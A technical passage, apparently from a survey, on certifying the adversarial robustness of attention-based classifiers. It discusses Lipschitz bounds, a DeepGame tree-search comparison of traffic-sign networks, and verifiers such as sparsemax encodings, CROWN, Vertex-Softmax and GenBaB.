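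The number of heads also matters. Castin and colleagues add up the heads' constants, so 12 heads with equal constants have a combined constant 12 times that of one head. *Is Smoothness the Key to Robustness?*, a 2024 comparison of attention and convolution models, takes the square root of the sum of their squares and multiplies it by ‖W_O‖. If ‖W_O‖ is 1, the factor is √12, or about 3.5.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) show how to bound the Lipschitz constant of a whole transformer in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They first find the largest token each layer can receive, then use these sizes to bound the constant of each attention layer, and finally combine the bounds across layers. To make this possible, they remove layer normalisation and divide the attention scores by k instead of √k. They also replace the sum X + block(X) with a weighted average of X and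 block(X), whose constant is at most 1 if the block's is.

### What small constants cost

Newhouse and colleagues trained text models with 145 million parameters in this way, limiting the size of the weight matrices throughout training. The accuracy is the share of next tokens (pieces of text) that the model predicts correctly:

| Lipschitz bound | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
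| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| No bound (standard model) | 39.4% |

The model in the third row also needed four times as much training text as the standard one. Its true constant is probably far below the bound of 10²⁶⁴, but a certificate can only use the bound. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the model's largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard model, so it was operating far from the worst case the bound allows for.

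L₂ attention, which Kim and colleagues proposed, instead scores two positions by the negative squared distance between one's query and the other's key, and uses the same matrix to compute queries and keys. This layer has a finite Lipschitz constant for inputs of any size. For 196 positions and one head with k = 64, and with matrices of norm 1, their L₂ bound on this constant is about 24.

Kim and colleagues compared standard attention with L₂ attention on predicting the next character of a text, where a lower loss is better. With two layers, the loss was 1.061 for standard attention and 1.168 for L₂ attention. Dividing each L₂ attention layer by a bound on its L∞ constant raised the loss to 1.246. Most of the difference disappeared in deeper networks, where the best losses were 1.017 for standard attention, 1.008 for L₂ attention and 1.029 for L₂ attention with the division. Standard attention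 failed to train beyond ten layers at the fixed learning rate they used, while the other two trained with up to 18.

There is less evidence for images. Yudin and colleagues trained a medium-sized vision transformer, ViT-B, with a penalty that lowers the softmax term q. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the strongest penalty they report lowered accuracy from 91.05% to 88.83%. Accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, rose from 2.10% to 3.62% for L∞ changes of up to 2/255. A weaker penalty left ordinary accuracy unchanged but raised accuracy under attack only to 2.45%. The penalty also lowered the slopes measured at the test images, but it doesn't guarantee a bound on how fast the outputs can change.

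Havens and colleagues do guarantee one around each image. They limited the norms of the weight matrices and replaced layer normalisation with a step that shortens tokens above a certain length and leaves the others alone. For small vision transformers on 1,000 test images from CIFAR-10, LoFAST could certify the following shares as correctly classified and safe within a given L₂ radius:

| Layers | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
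|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29.1% | 16.0% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 11.9% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 27.6% | 8.3% | 0.0% |

The bound on how fast a network's outputs can change grows with every layer, so deeper networks are harder to certify. Stricter limits on the weights reduce this growth, but Havens and colleagues found that the strictest limit they tried also reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. Smaller weights also bring the logits closer together, which leaves a smaller margin to certify.

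Work from 2026 has not removed these difficulties. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review, describes the bounds for standard attention as growing with the number of positions and the size of the input. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) constructs transformers with a Lipschitz constant of 1, but this covers only changes to one token with the others fixed. Changes to the other tokens are covered by a separate constant that depends on the range of inputs. This second constant matters for images because altering one patch changes what every other patch attends to. *Vision Transformer Finetuning Benefits from Non-Smooth Components* (2026) argues that less smooth components help when a trained vision transformer is adapted to a new task, which gives developers a reason not to want small constants.

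### What the grid requires

The slope condition of Theorem 1 requires D ≤ 2g/S, where g is the confidence margin at a grid point and S is the largest sum of two class constants. For a 24 × 24 colour image with τ = 0.01, D is √1,728 × 0.01 = 0.416 under L₂. With a margin of 0.9, this means

S ≤ 2 × 0.9/0.416 = 4.3.

A margin of 0.9 is generous, since the condition has to hold at every grid point, including those where the network is least confident.

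To compare 4.3 with bounds for networks, we have to convert it from confidences to logits. When the logits change by a vector of length u, the final softmax changes any one confidence by at most 0.354u. S is therefore at most 0.707 times the constant of the network up to the logits, so a constant of 6.1 or less is enough to keep S within 4.3.

In a plain convolutional network, that constant is at most the product of the layers' norms, if the activation functions between them have a constant of 1. With 16 layers, the norms could average 1.12. In a 12-layer vision transformer, the 24 factors of 1 + L could average 1.078, so each block could have a constant L of about 0.078, even if all the other parts of the network had a constant of 1. By comparison, Yudin and colleagues' bound is 42 for a single attention head with 196 positions, matrices of norm 1 and token vectors of length at most 1.

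Some networks can meet the requirement. Newhouse and colleagues trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, both about 45% accurate, with Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,618.8. They divide Euclidean distances by the square root of the number of entries. With 3,072 inputs and 10 logits, the Euclidean equivalents of the bounds are 0.87 and 435, provided that pixel values enter the network on a scale from 0 to 1. The first network's S is then at most 0.61, so for images of this size and τ = 0.01, it would satisfy the condition at every grid point with a margin of at least 0.17. The second network would need a margin of 85, which is impossible because a margin can't exceed 1. Their bounds of 10 to 10²⁶⁴ for text models can't be converted this way because they measure changes to text tokens.

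The results of Havens and colleagues allow a more direct test for vision transformers. The condition requires a certified radius of at least ½D at every grid point. For a CIFAR-10 image, ½D is 0.277 with τ = 0.01, and still 0.109 with a step of one brightness level. LoFAST certified a radius of 0.1 for at most 3% of the images, so with these bounds at least 97% would already fail the condition at the original image.

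Better bounds can help only so far, because they cannot fall below the true constants. If an image has a margin of 0.9 and an adversarial example at distance r, then S must be at least 0.9/r. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack with L∞ changes of up to 2/255 fooled the standard ViT-B of Yudin and colleagues on nearly all the images it had classified correctly. For a 32 × 32 colour image, such a change has an L₂ length of at most 0.435. If any of the fooled images had a margin of 0.9, S is at least 2.07 for that network. The condition with τ = 0.01 allows S to be at most 3.25 for images of this size.

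## The traffic-sign experiment: tree search on networks with and without attention

In 2022, Xin Zhang ran DeepGame on three traffic-sign classifiers, one purely convolutional and two with attention layers, and compared the bounds. Marta Kwiatkowska, one of DeepGame's authors, supervised the work, which was a final-year undergraduate project at the University of Oxford. Zhang's online CV lists no publication from the project, so it has probably not been peer reviewed. However, Zhang gives every layer of each network and the settings of both searches, and has released the modified code, so others can check most of the work.

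### The three networks

All three networks sort 24 × 24 colour images into the 43 classes of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. The plain network follows a design from Wu and colleagues, with four convolutional layers, max-pooling after the second and fourth, and three fully connected layers at the end.

The self-attention network replaces the first and third convolutional layers with attention-augmented ones. In each, convolution produces three quarters of the output channels and a single self-attention head produces the rest. The first head works on 576 positions and the second on 121. Zhang left out the terms that Bello and colleagues added to represent the distance between positions. Without them, two pixels of the same colour get the same attention output in the first layer wherever they are in the image, because each position there holds only three colour values.

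The third network adds CBAM's spatial attention, but not its channel attention, after each of the four convolutional layers. Zhang's version also adds the original feature map to the weighted one. This in effect multiplies each position by a number between 1 and 2, so the attention can emphasise a position but can't suppress it.

| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
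| Plain | 632,171 | 95.58% | 93.27% |
| Self-attention | 851,163 | 98.73% | 94.73% |
| Spatial attention | 632,567 | 98.00% | 94.66% |

Each spatial attention layer has only 99 parameters. The self-attention network has 218,992 more parameters than the plain one, but hardly any of them are in the attention heads. The augmented layers pad the edges of their input, so the feature maps stay larger and the first fully connected layer receives 2,048 numbers instead of 1,152, which adds 229,376 parameters. Attention adds 7,760, and the smaller convolutions have 18,912 fewer. The remaining 768 belong to two batch normalisation layers, absent from the other two networks, which rescale each channel using statistics collected during training.

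Zhang tried attention-channel shares of 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and chose among them by accuracy. Validation accuracy was highest at 25% and much lower at 100%.

The image size was a compromise. At the original 48 × 48 pixels, the attention networks were slightly less accurate than the plain one, and Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) barely reached the third layer of its tree in an hour. Because the players alternate, the tree covered little more than the first change to the image, and the later changes were chosen at random. At 24 × 24, the search went deeper and the attention networks were slightly more accurate than the plain one. At 12 × 12, all three networks were much less accurate.

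To compare robustness, Zhang randomly chose one image from each of the 43 classes, using only images that all three networks classified correctly.

### Changes to DeepGame

Zhang moved DeepGame to a newer version of TensorFlow, the software library it runs on, and made it run many searches in parallel. The main change to the algorithms is in A* search. The original code never undid a move, but it expanded the same image again each time it reached that image through the same moves in a different order.

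Zhang's version describes each image by its changed dimensions and the number of steps in each, and discards any image it has already generated. Discarding these duplicates loses no information, because an image's value in the search doesn't depend on how the search reached it. In tests with a 30-minute limit, the new version found larger lower bounds on several randomly chosen images.

Removing duplicates brings only a limited gain at the depths the search can reach. It halves the number of images two moves from the original and divides the number at three moves by almost six, but this still leaves 6.9 billion different images within three moves.

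Zhang also fixed a bug in MCTS. DeepGame's code saves time by skipping moves that barely change the network's outputs. This sometimes removed every move from a node, especially on the attention networks, and caused an error. Zhang's version deletes such a node and selects another. If an already expanded node loses all its children this way, the search ends.

With this shortcut, MCTS may never find the nearest adversarial example, however long it runs, because that example might require two changes that only have an effect together. The shortcut could also distort the comparison between networks. When a network is almost certain of a class, a single change hardly affects its confidences, so the code drops many moves. This may have happened with the attention networks, since they fitted the training data more closely. The search then has fewer moves to try, and the remaining ones are more likely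 to affect the classification.

### What a grid step of 1 does

Both searches cover an L₂ radius of 10 around the image and accept any wrong class. Zhang set the grid step τ to 0.01 for A* and to 1 for MCTS. DeepGame's definitions allow no step larger than 1.

DeepGame clips pixel values at 0 and 1, so a step of 1 always changes a colour channel to 0 or 1. A channel at 0.3, for example, either rises by 0.7 or falls by 0.3. The search therefore considers only images in which each channel is 0, 1 or its original value.

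Wicker and colleagues made similarly extreme changes in SafeCV, and Wu and colleagues used τ = 1 when they compared attacks by the number of pixels changed. The size of each change makes no difference to that count, but it does affect the L₂ distance. Two classifiers of two-pixel pictures show how a step of 1 can distort a comparison. Both start from (0.3, 0.4) in class A:

| Where class B begins | Exact L₂ MSR | Best upper bound with τ = 1 |
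|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ above 1.15 | 0.318 | 0.600 |
| x₂ below 0.02 | 0.380 | 0.400 |

The second classifier has the larger safe radius, but its upper bound is smaller because its class border happens to lie close to an extreme value. Both upper bounds are valid and are the best possible with this step, but ranking the classifiers by them would give the wrong order.

On real images, a search with a step of τ = 1 cannot make small changes spread over many pixels. Shifting all 1,728 dimensions of a 24 × 24 colour image by 0.01 changes it by 0.416 in L₂. If the image is a uniform mid-grey, a single move with τ = 1 changes it by 0.5, so the search could never find an adversarial example as close as 0.416, even if the network had many. The upper bounds therefore mainly measure how easily a few extreme changes fool a network.

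The large step does make the search much faster. To leave the radius of 10, a play-out must change just over 400 dimensions of a mid-grey image, which takes a few hundred moves instead of the roughly 10,000 needed with τ = 0.1.

### Upper bounds

Zhang compared the networks by counting the images on which each had the best bound, meaning the smallest upper bound or the largest lower bound. The count considers both the bound at the end of the search and the network that had the best bound for the most iterations:

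| Best bound | Plain | Self-attention | Spatial attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper, at the end | 21.95% | 48.78% | 29.27% |
| Upper, for most iterations | 24.39% | 51.22% | 24.39% |
| Lower, at the end | 39.15% | 37.98% | 22.87% |
| Lower, for most iterations | 45.74% | 36.43% | 17.83% |

MCTS found adversarial examples for all three networks on 41 of the 43 images. The shares in the first row correspond to 9, 20 and 12 of these 41. On each of the other two images, the search found no adversarial example for at least one network. The shares exclude these two images, which could be very informative about the networks' relative robustness if the search succeeded on the other networks.

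The self-attention network had the smallest upper bound most often, on just under half of the images. If each network were equally likely to have the smallest bound, the expected count would be 13.67 images per network. A chi-squared test against that expectation gives a statistic of 4.73 and a p-value of about 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 9% of the time.

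Counting only the winner also hides how the self-attention network compares with the plain one. On the 12 images where the spatial attention network came first, the other two could be in either order, so the self-attention network had a smaller bound than the plain one on anywhere from 20 to 32 of the 41 images. At 20, the two would be practically level. The count also treats a difference of 0.01 the same as a difference of 2.

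The closest adversarial examples could look very similar to the original. For one "speed limit 20" sign, MCTS found adversarial examples that the plain network classified as "speed limit 30" with a confidence of 0.643, the self-attention network as "speed limit 30" with 0.734, and the spatial attention network as "speed limit 80" with 0.956. Zhang considers some of the attention networks' adversarial examples more dangerous than the plain network's because they were almost indistinguishable from the original sign.

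On most images, the search also found more adversarial examples for the self-attention network than for the others. Most searches found over a hundred, although some found fewer than ten. Zhang suggests that the self-attention network may have more adversarial examples close to the original image. But a play-out succeeds if it finds an adversarial example anywhere within a radius of 10, so the count mostly reflects how often random extreme changes fool the network. A network that misclassifies many heavily altered images can still be safe against small changes.

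### Varying the search settings

Zhang repeated the MCTS runs with different settings to see whether the ranking would change. The default was ten features ranked by saliency and an exploration constant R of √2. The variations used two, four, six or eight features; set R to 0.5, 1, 2 or 4; or replaced saliency with SIFT.

The ranking of the networks hardly changed. The self-attention network still yielded the most adversarial examples on most images, and each network tended to have the smallest upper bound on the same images as before. So the result probably isn't just due to the randomness of the play-outs. But the variations provide no statistical evidence beyond the original 41 images, because they reuse the same networks and images.

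For a given network, the settings had no clear effect on the bounds. Using two features gave the best bound on the largest share of images, but on both attention networks ten features did about as well, and the values in between did worse. An R of √2 did best on all three networks, with 4 close behind on the plain and self-attention networks. Saliency did slightly better than SIFT on those two networks and slightly worse on the spatial attention network. If the features guided the search strongly, the results would probably change more steadily with the number of features.

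Features still gave some information about where the networks were vulnerable. On most images, the pixels ranked most salient were on the sign. Close adversarial examples tended to change these pixels, while more distant ones changed many features.

On some images, the self-attention network's most influential pixels were more scattered than those of the other networks. Zhang suggests that the network may focus on several things at once, not all of them important for the classification, and cites a 2022 study of attention networks by Liao and colleagues as support. A simpler explanation is that self-attention lets any pixel affect every position.

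### Lower bounds

A* search involves no randomness and doesn't use features, so Zhang ran it once for each network and image. The shares of images on which each network had the largest final lower bound work out to 16.83, 16.33 and 9.83 of the 43 images, and the fractions suggest that Zhang divided ties between the networks. The same chi-squared test gives a statistic of about 2.1 (p = 0.35). The ties make the test only approximate, but chance could easily produce differences this large.

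The upper and lower bounds also rank the networks differently. The self-attention network looks the least robust by its upper bounds, but its lower bounds are about as good as those of the plain network. The spatial attention network has the largest lower bound least often, so it would be the least robust if we read the lower bounds the same way as the upper ones.

However, the lower bounds are not a good measure of robustness. Zhang did not know a Lipschitz constant for the networks and assumed that τ = 0.01 was small enough, so Zhang says the outputs of A* may not be real lower bounds. Even if we accept the assumption, the allowance for images between the grid points is far larger than any bound the search could reach. The results also don't cover every image that a file can store, because a step of 0.01 is about two and a half brightness levels.

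A larger lower bound can even indicate a more sensitive network, because the bound depends on how far from the original the search has expanded images. If single moves barely affect a network's margin, the search has to expand up to 3,456 images at distance 0.01 before it expands any at 0.014. If another network's margin drops quickly in some direction, the search follows that direction and soon expands images several moves away. After the same number of iterations, the second network has the larger bound, although its predictions are easier to change.

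Zhang plots both bounds for one test image. They approach each other more and more slowly, and the lower bound remains orders of magnitude below the upper one. The images A* reached looked the same as the original. Zhang partly blames the small τ and concludes that, if the theory requires such a small step, these algorithms can't give tight bounds in a reasonable time.

### Running times and equal numbers of iterations

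An iteration of MCTS took a few seconds when the play-outs quickly found adversarial examples, and up to a few minutes when they had to go beyond the radius of 10. Zhang ran three play-outs from every new node, which takes about three times as long as one. An iteration of A* took seconds at first but hours once the tree had grown. The searches ran on a server with six graphics cards and four 20-core processors.

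Because of these differences, Zhang compared the networks after the same number of iterations instead of the same amount of time. If the searches for one image ran for different numbers of iterations, Zhang used only the results up to the last iteration of the shortest search.

The same number of MCTS iterations can involve different amounts of work. The number of nodes an iteration adds depends on the size of the feature and on how many moves the code has left out, and play-outs vary in length. Zhang acknowledges that neither time nor iterations gives a fair comparison, and leaves finding a better standard to future work. One candidate is the number of times the search runs the network, which measures how many images the search has tested and doesn't depend on how busy the server is.

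On most images, the upper bound came close to its final value within the first few iterations, so the exact stopping point probably had little effect on the ranking. Zhang points out that this doesn't show the bounds had reached the true finite radius.

### Whether self-attention is less robust

Zhang draws conclusions of different strengths from these results. The mildest is that the attention networks are not necessarily more robust than the plain one. In the *Curriculum Vitae*, Zhang similarly writes that attention networks "may not be more robust". The experiment supports this, since neither attention network did consistently better.

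The stronger conclusion is that the self-attention network "may be less robust", while spatial attention may suit image classification better because it is closer to a plain convolutional network. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference in upper bounds could be due to chance and the lower bounds don't favour spatial attention. A smaller upper bound may also just mean that the search was easier, for example because the code skipped more useless moves.

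Even if the self-attention network is less robust than the plain one, attention may not be the reason, because the two networks also differ in padding, the width of the first fully connected layer and batch normalisation. Batch normalisation is the most obvious alternative explanation. In a separate experiment, Wu compared seven networks for handwritten digits on 1,000 test images, using bounds on the average number of pixels an attacker has to change. In two pairs of networks, the one with additional batch normalisation had a lower average. Wu concludes that batch normalisation might reduce robustness even though it improves accuracy. The networks also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. But changing a few pixels as much as necessary is very similar to Zhang's search with τ = 1, so batch normalisation could have had the same effect there.

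Zhang also trained only one network of each type. Networks with the same layers can differ in robustness if they start from different random weights, and the experiment can't separate this variation from the effect of attention. Testing more images wouldn't help, because with enough images, two networks without attention could also show a statistically significant difference.

Zhang acknowledges that 43 images are too few for statistical conclusions and that the observations apply only to these networks and images. Zhang also notes that the project covers only two attention mechanisms and one dataset, and that the safe radius around individual images isn't the only notion of robustness.

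### What a decisive repeat would need

A more convincing experiment would train several networks of each type and keep the padding, normalisation and fully connected layers the same, so that the two types differ only in their attention layers. If we rank three plain and three attention networks by their average upper bound, the attention networks have a 1 in 20 chance of taking the bottom three places by luck. With five of each, the chance that they take the bottom five places is 1 in 252.

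The experiment should also use more images, though this matters less. If the true shares were the 22%, 49% and 29% that Zhang found, a chi-squared test on about 84 images would have an 80% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. Comparing the distances on each image would use the data better than counting winners. The comparison should also include images on which the search fails, treating the nearest adversarial example as farther away than the search could establish.

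The upper bounds need an independent check. Gradient-based attacks can find small changes spread over many pixels, which MCTS with τ = 1 can't, but Zhang didn't run any. If the self-attention network still had smaller upper bounds after several strong attacks, it would be less likely that they were smaller only because the tree search was easier on that network.

To prove that one network is less robust than another at a given image, we need the first network's upper bound to be smaller than a valid lower bound for the second. Zhang's lower bounds were much too small for this, and they may also be invalid. A repeat of the experiment would need another way to calculate lower bounds, such as one that uses the network's weights. It is unclear whether anyone has since run a tree search like DeepGame's on other attention classifiers.

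## Exact and bound-propagating verifiers for attention networks

Verifiers that work from a network's weights can provide the valid lower bounds that Zhang's comparison lacked. They calculate output limits that hold for every image in a ball, instead of testing images one at a time. Most use the L∞ norm, so every input dimension may change by up to ε at once.

### Binary search over radii

Like Reluplex, these verifiers usually test one radius ε at a time. Binary search bounds the maximum safe radius by repeatedly testing an ε between the current bounds. If the verifier proves the ball safe, the lower bound rises to ε. If it finds an adversarial example, the upper bound falls to that example's distance. If it runs out of time, neither bound moves. Starting from an interval of 0 to 0.5, nine conclusive tests narrow the range to less than 0.001, regardless of the number of input dimensions.

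Verifiers usually start from scratch for each radius, although the network and the image stay the same. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids some of this repeated work for ReLU networks. A verifier for such a network makes assumptions about which units are active. Suppose it proves that the ball of radius 0.1 around an image contains no adversarial example with unit 5 active and unit 12 inactive. Then no smaller ball around that image contains one either. The method stores this combination, called a conflict, and skips it when testing smaller radii. Larger balls contain additional images, so the conflict may not hold there.

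After the verifier proves a radius safe, binary search tests only larger radii, so the conflicts from that proof are of no further use. The savings must therefore come from conflicts found in searches that ended with an adversarial example or a timeout.

Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 1,000 MNIST digits, using a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 256 units and aiming for an interval of 0.001. Reusing conflicts cut the average time per digit from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds and raised the number of digits whose radius the verifier could determine within the time limit from 160 to 185. The verifier still could not determine the radius for more than four fifths of the digits, even though the network was small and had no attention.

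### Encoding attention exactly

An exact verifier encodes the whole network as constraints and uses a solver to find the nearest input that the network misclassifies. ReLU layers need only linear constraints and variables that are 0 or 1. Softmax doesn't fit this format because it contains exponentials. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers More Robust?*, replace it with sparsemax, which also turns scores into weights that add up to 1 but is piecewise linear.

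Sparsemax subtracts a threshold t from every score and sets negative results to 0, with t chosen so that the weights add up to 1. Position 3 in the earlier three-position example had scores of 0.75, 1.5 and 2.25. Softmax turns these into weights of 0.132, 0.279 and 0.590. Sparsemax uses t = 1.375 and gives 0, 0.125 and 0.875.

The solver has to find t for scores that are themselves unknown, because they depend on the altered input. Liao and colleagues encode this in three steps:

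1. A table of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in each row and column, rearranges the scores into descending order û₁ ≥ û₂ ≥ … ≥ û_N.
2. For each k, the encoding computes ρ_k = 1 + kû_k − (û₁ + … + û_k). The kth-highest score has a positive weight exactly when ρ_k is positive. A variable ζ_k, which can only be 0 or 1, records this through the constraints ρ_k ≤ ζ_k and −ρ_k + η ≤ M(1 − ζ_k), where η is tiny and M is large enough never to exclude a valid case.
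3. The sum of all ζ_k is the number s of positive weights, and t must satisfy s·t = û₁ + … + û_s − 1.

In the example, ρ is 1, 0.25 and −1.25, so s is 2 and t is (3.75 − 1)/2 = 1.375.

Attention also multiplies queries by keys and weights by values. These products make the problem a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program, in which some variables are whole numbers and some constraints multiply two variables. Liao and colleagues also simplify layer normalisation by leaving out the division by the standard deviation. The answer is exact for a network trained with these replacements, but doesn't apply to a softmax network with the same layout.

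They used the method on a lane-departure warning system, which predicts whether a car is about to leave its lane and on which side. The input covers the past second in ten time steps, each with 14 numbers such as speed, distance from the lane centre and time to collision with nearby vehicles. They allowed perturbations only in the last time step. The transformer had one layer with two heads of four dimensions each, but the encoding still needed about 4,000 linear constraints, 700 quadratic constraints and 2,500 binary variables.

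Liao and colleagues search outwards in shells instead of using binary search, for example first up to a distance of 0.01, then from 0.01 to 0.02. If the solver runs out of time, the shells it has already cleared still provide a lower bound. The shell search and tighter limits on the sparsemax weights together cut the average time on five test inputs from 2,367 to 223 seconds.

The comparison network was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made by replacing the transformer's attention block with a small fully connected network so that the parameter counts were similar. The transformer was slightly more accurate (98.31% vs. 97.46%). It had the larger L₁ radius on 26 of 60 inputs and the smaller on 32, with two ties. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about half the time.

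A second test had a clearer result. Liao and colleagues trained five MLPs and five transformers and checked each network on 20 inputs at a radius of 0.01. The MLPs were safe in all 100 cases, but the transformers were safe in only 69. At least two transformers must have failed, since there were 31 failures and each network faced only 20 inputs. Liao and colleagues conclude that transformers are not necessarily more robust, and note that this contrasts with several attack-based studies of images. The experiment did not include convolutional networks, and its inputs are far smaller than any image in Zhang's experiment.

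### How linear bounds pass through a network

Bound propagation gives up exactness for speed. CROWN and its successors enclose every nonlinear operation between two linear functions, one that never exceeds it and one that never falls below it. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, describe how this works from the output backwards. The verifier starts with the score of the correct class minus that of a wrong one, written as a linear function of the last hidden layer. It then replaces each hidden value with its lower linear function if the coefficient is positive, and with its upper one if the coefficient is negative. Repeating this layer by layer gives a bound in terms of the input alone:

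score difference ≥ a·x + b, for every x in the ball.

Under L∞, the right-hand side is lowest when every dimension moves by ε in its worst direction, which gives

a·x₀ + b − ε(|a₁| + … + |a_n|),

where x₀ is the original picture. If this is positive for every wrong class, the ball is safe.

In the two-pixel classifier, the class depends on the sign of 4(1.15 − x₁ − x₂), which is already linear. Its lowest value in the ball of radius ε around (0.3, 0.4) is 1.8 − 8ε. This is positive up to ε = 0.225, which is the exact radius, whereas the Lipschitz certificate gave 0.179.

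The looseness comes from the nonlinear operations. If a ReLU's input can lie anywhere between −1 and 2, the lowest straight line above it rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 2 at an input of 2. At an input of 0, this line allows an output of 0.67, but the real output is 0. If the input range lies entirely on one side of 0, the ReLU is linear there and causes no error.

### Why products and softmax loosen the bounds

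In a convolution, one factor of every product is a fixed weight, so the operation is linear. In attention, both factors depend on the image. Suppose q lies between q_L and q_U, and k between k_L and k_U. Since q − q_L and k_U − k are never negative, neither is their product. Multiplying it out gives a linear upper bound:

qk ≤ k_U·q + q_L·k − q_L·k_U.

The error of this bound is exactly (q − q_L)(k_U − k). At worst, this is the width of q's range multiplied by the width of k's range. If both run from −1 to 1, the bound at q = 1 and k = −1 is 3, while the true product is −1. Doubling ε roughly doubles both widths, so it roughly quadruples the worst-case error. Each attention score in a head with 64 dimensions is a sum of 64 such products.

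A second upper bound, k_L·q + q_U·k − q_U·k_L, is exact at the corner where the first is worst. The smaller of the two is tighter than either alone, but it isn't linear. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, express this minimum with a ReLU, since the smaller of two numbers u and v equals u − max(0, u − v). Existing methods for bounding ReLUs can then find a good linear compromise. On ten text sentiment classifiers, Liu and colleagues report more precise results than an earlier linear method for most of 1,400 verification tasks, though their method is slower.

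Softmax adds another source of error, because the weights depend on each other. At position 3 again, the attention averages the values 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and the actual output is 1.229. Suppose the verifier has bounded each score only to within 0.5. A simple approach is to bound each weight separately, using its own lowest score and the highest scores of the others. This gives minimum weights of 0.053, 0.124 and 0.346, and a lower bound of 0.670 on the output. The output can never be that low, because those weights add up to only 0.523 and softmax weights always add up to 1.

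### Solving the softmax step exactly

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, calculate the lowest possible output exactly for given score ranges and fixed values. Raising one score while the others stay fixed always moves the weighted average towards the corresponding value, so the minimum occurs with each score at the top or bottom of its range. This leaves 2^K possible combinations for K positions.

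Most of these combinations are unnecessary. To make the average low, the positions with low values should have high scores, and those with high values should have low scores. After sorting the positions by value, it is enough to try every cut-off between the two groups, which gives K + 1 candidates. The three-position example has four:

| Positions with their highest scores | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 1.229 |
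| First | 1.095 |
| First and second | 1.068 |
| All | 1.229 |

The lowest possible output is therefore 1.068, compared with 0.670 from bounding each weight separately. With 196 positions, there are 197 candidates instead of about 10⁵⁹. Actual verifiers use better relaxations than the simple approach above, but Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no relaxation using only the values and the separate score ranges can give a tighter bound than theirs.

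They built this step into a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small image classifiers with one attention layer. The last two columns show the percentage of images that each method certified:

| Dataset | ε | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| MNIST, 0 or 1, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
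| MNIST, all digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.01 | 45.6 | 48.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.005 | 12.6 | 15.0 |
| CIFAR-10 in greyscale | 0.01 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

The MNIST percentages count only correctly classified images, while the others count all images. The networks for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-10 also had a fully connected block after the attention layer, and the verifier used the better of the CROWN and Vertex-Softmax bounds. These networks correctly classified 70.8% of the Fashion-MNIST images and 34.6% of the CIFAR-10 images.

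The largest gains are on telling 0 from 1. With all ten digits, the verifier certified only about one in eight correctly classified images at ε = 0.02. On Fashion-MNIST, it certified 25.2% at the same ε for a smaller network and 14.0% for a larger one, though the smaller network's accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

Treating the scores as independent still loses information. For example, raising all scores by the same amount leaves the weights unchanged, but separate ranges can't capture that the scores move together. The verifier also bounds the values separately from the weights, although both depend on the same image. In a tiny test problem with a single row of attention, this second simplification caused about three quarters of the remaining gap.

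The softmax calculation takes almost no time, but computing the bounds it needs takes longer. For a full MNIST network with a fully connected block, plain CROWN took about 0.11 seconds per image and the combined method took 1.13 seconds. The networks had no layer normalisation, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi acknowledge that their tests don't cover deep transformers.

### Branch and bound

When the linear bounds are too loose to determine whether a ball is safe, branch and bound splits the problem in two and bounds each part again. For a ReLU with inputs between −1 and 2, one subproblem assumes that the input is negative and the other that it is positive. The ReLU is linear in both, so bounding it no longer adds error. The verifier has proved the ball safe once it has proved every subproblem safe.

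This produces a search tree in which each node stands for all the images in the ball that satisfy certain assumptions about the network's internal values, whereas a node in DeepGame's tree is a single image. One successful bound proves all the images in a node safe, so branch and bound can sometimes prove a ball safe within minutes, even if it contains far too many images to test one by one.

A verifier can also split the range of an input dimension, which works best when the input has few dimensions. Elsaleh and colleagues did this for a spacecraft-docking problem with four dimensions, where each half inherited the conflicts found for the whole range. This cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds.

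For attention networks, a verifier needs to split operations other than ReLUs. Shi and colleagues' verifier, GenBaB, can split the input range of any nonlinear operation, including exponentials, products and divisions, and it can split at points other than 0. Before verification, it works out which splitting points give the tightest linear bounds and stores those points in a table. During the search, it estimates how much each possible split would improve the final bound and picks a promising one.

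They tested GenBaB on small vision transformers for CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255. They trained the networks on adversarial examples, because ordinary networks are usually too fragile for verification unless ε is much smaller. They also removed the images that plain CROWN could already certify and those on which an attack succeeded, and kept at most 100 of the rest for each network. With a limit of 300 seconds, the verifiers certified the following numbers of images:

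| Vision transformer | Images tested | No splitting | ReLU splits only | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

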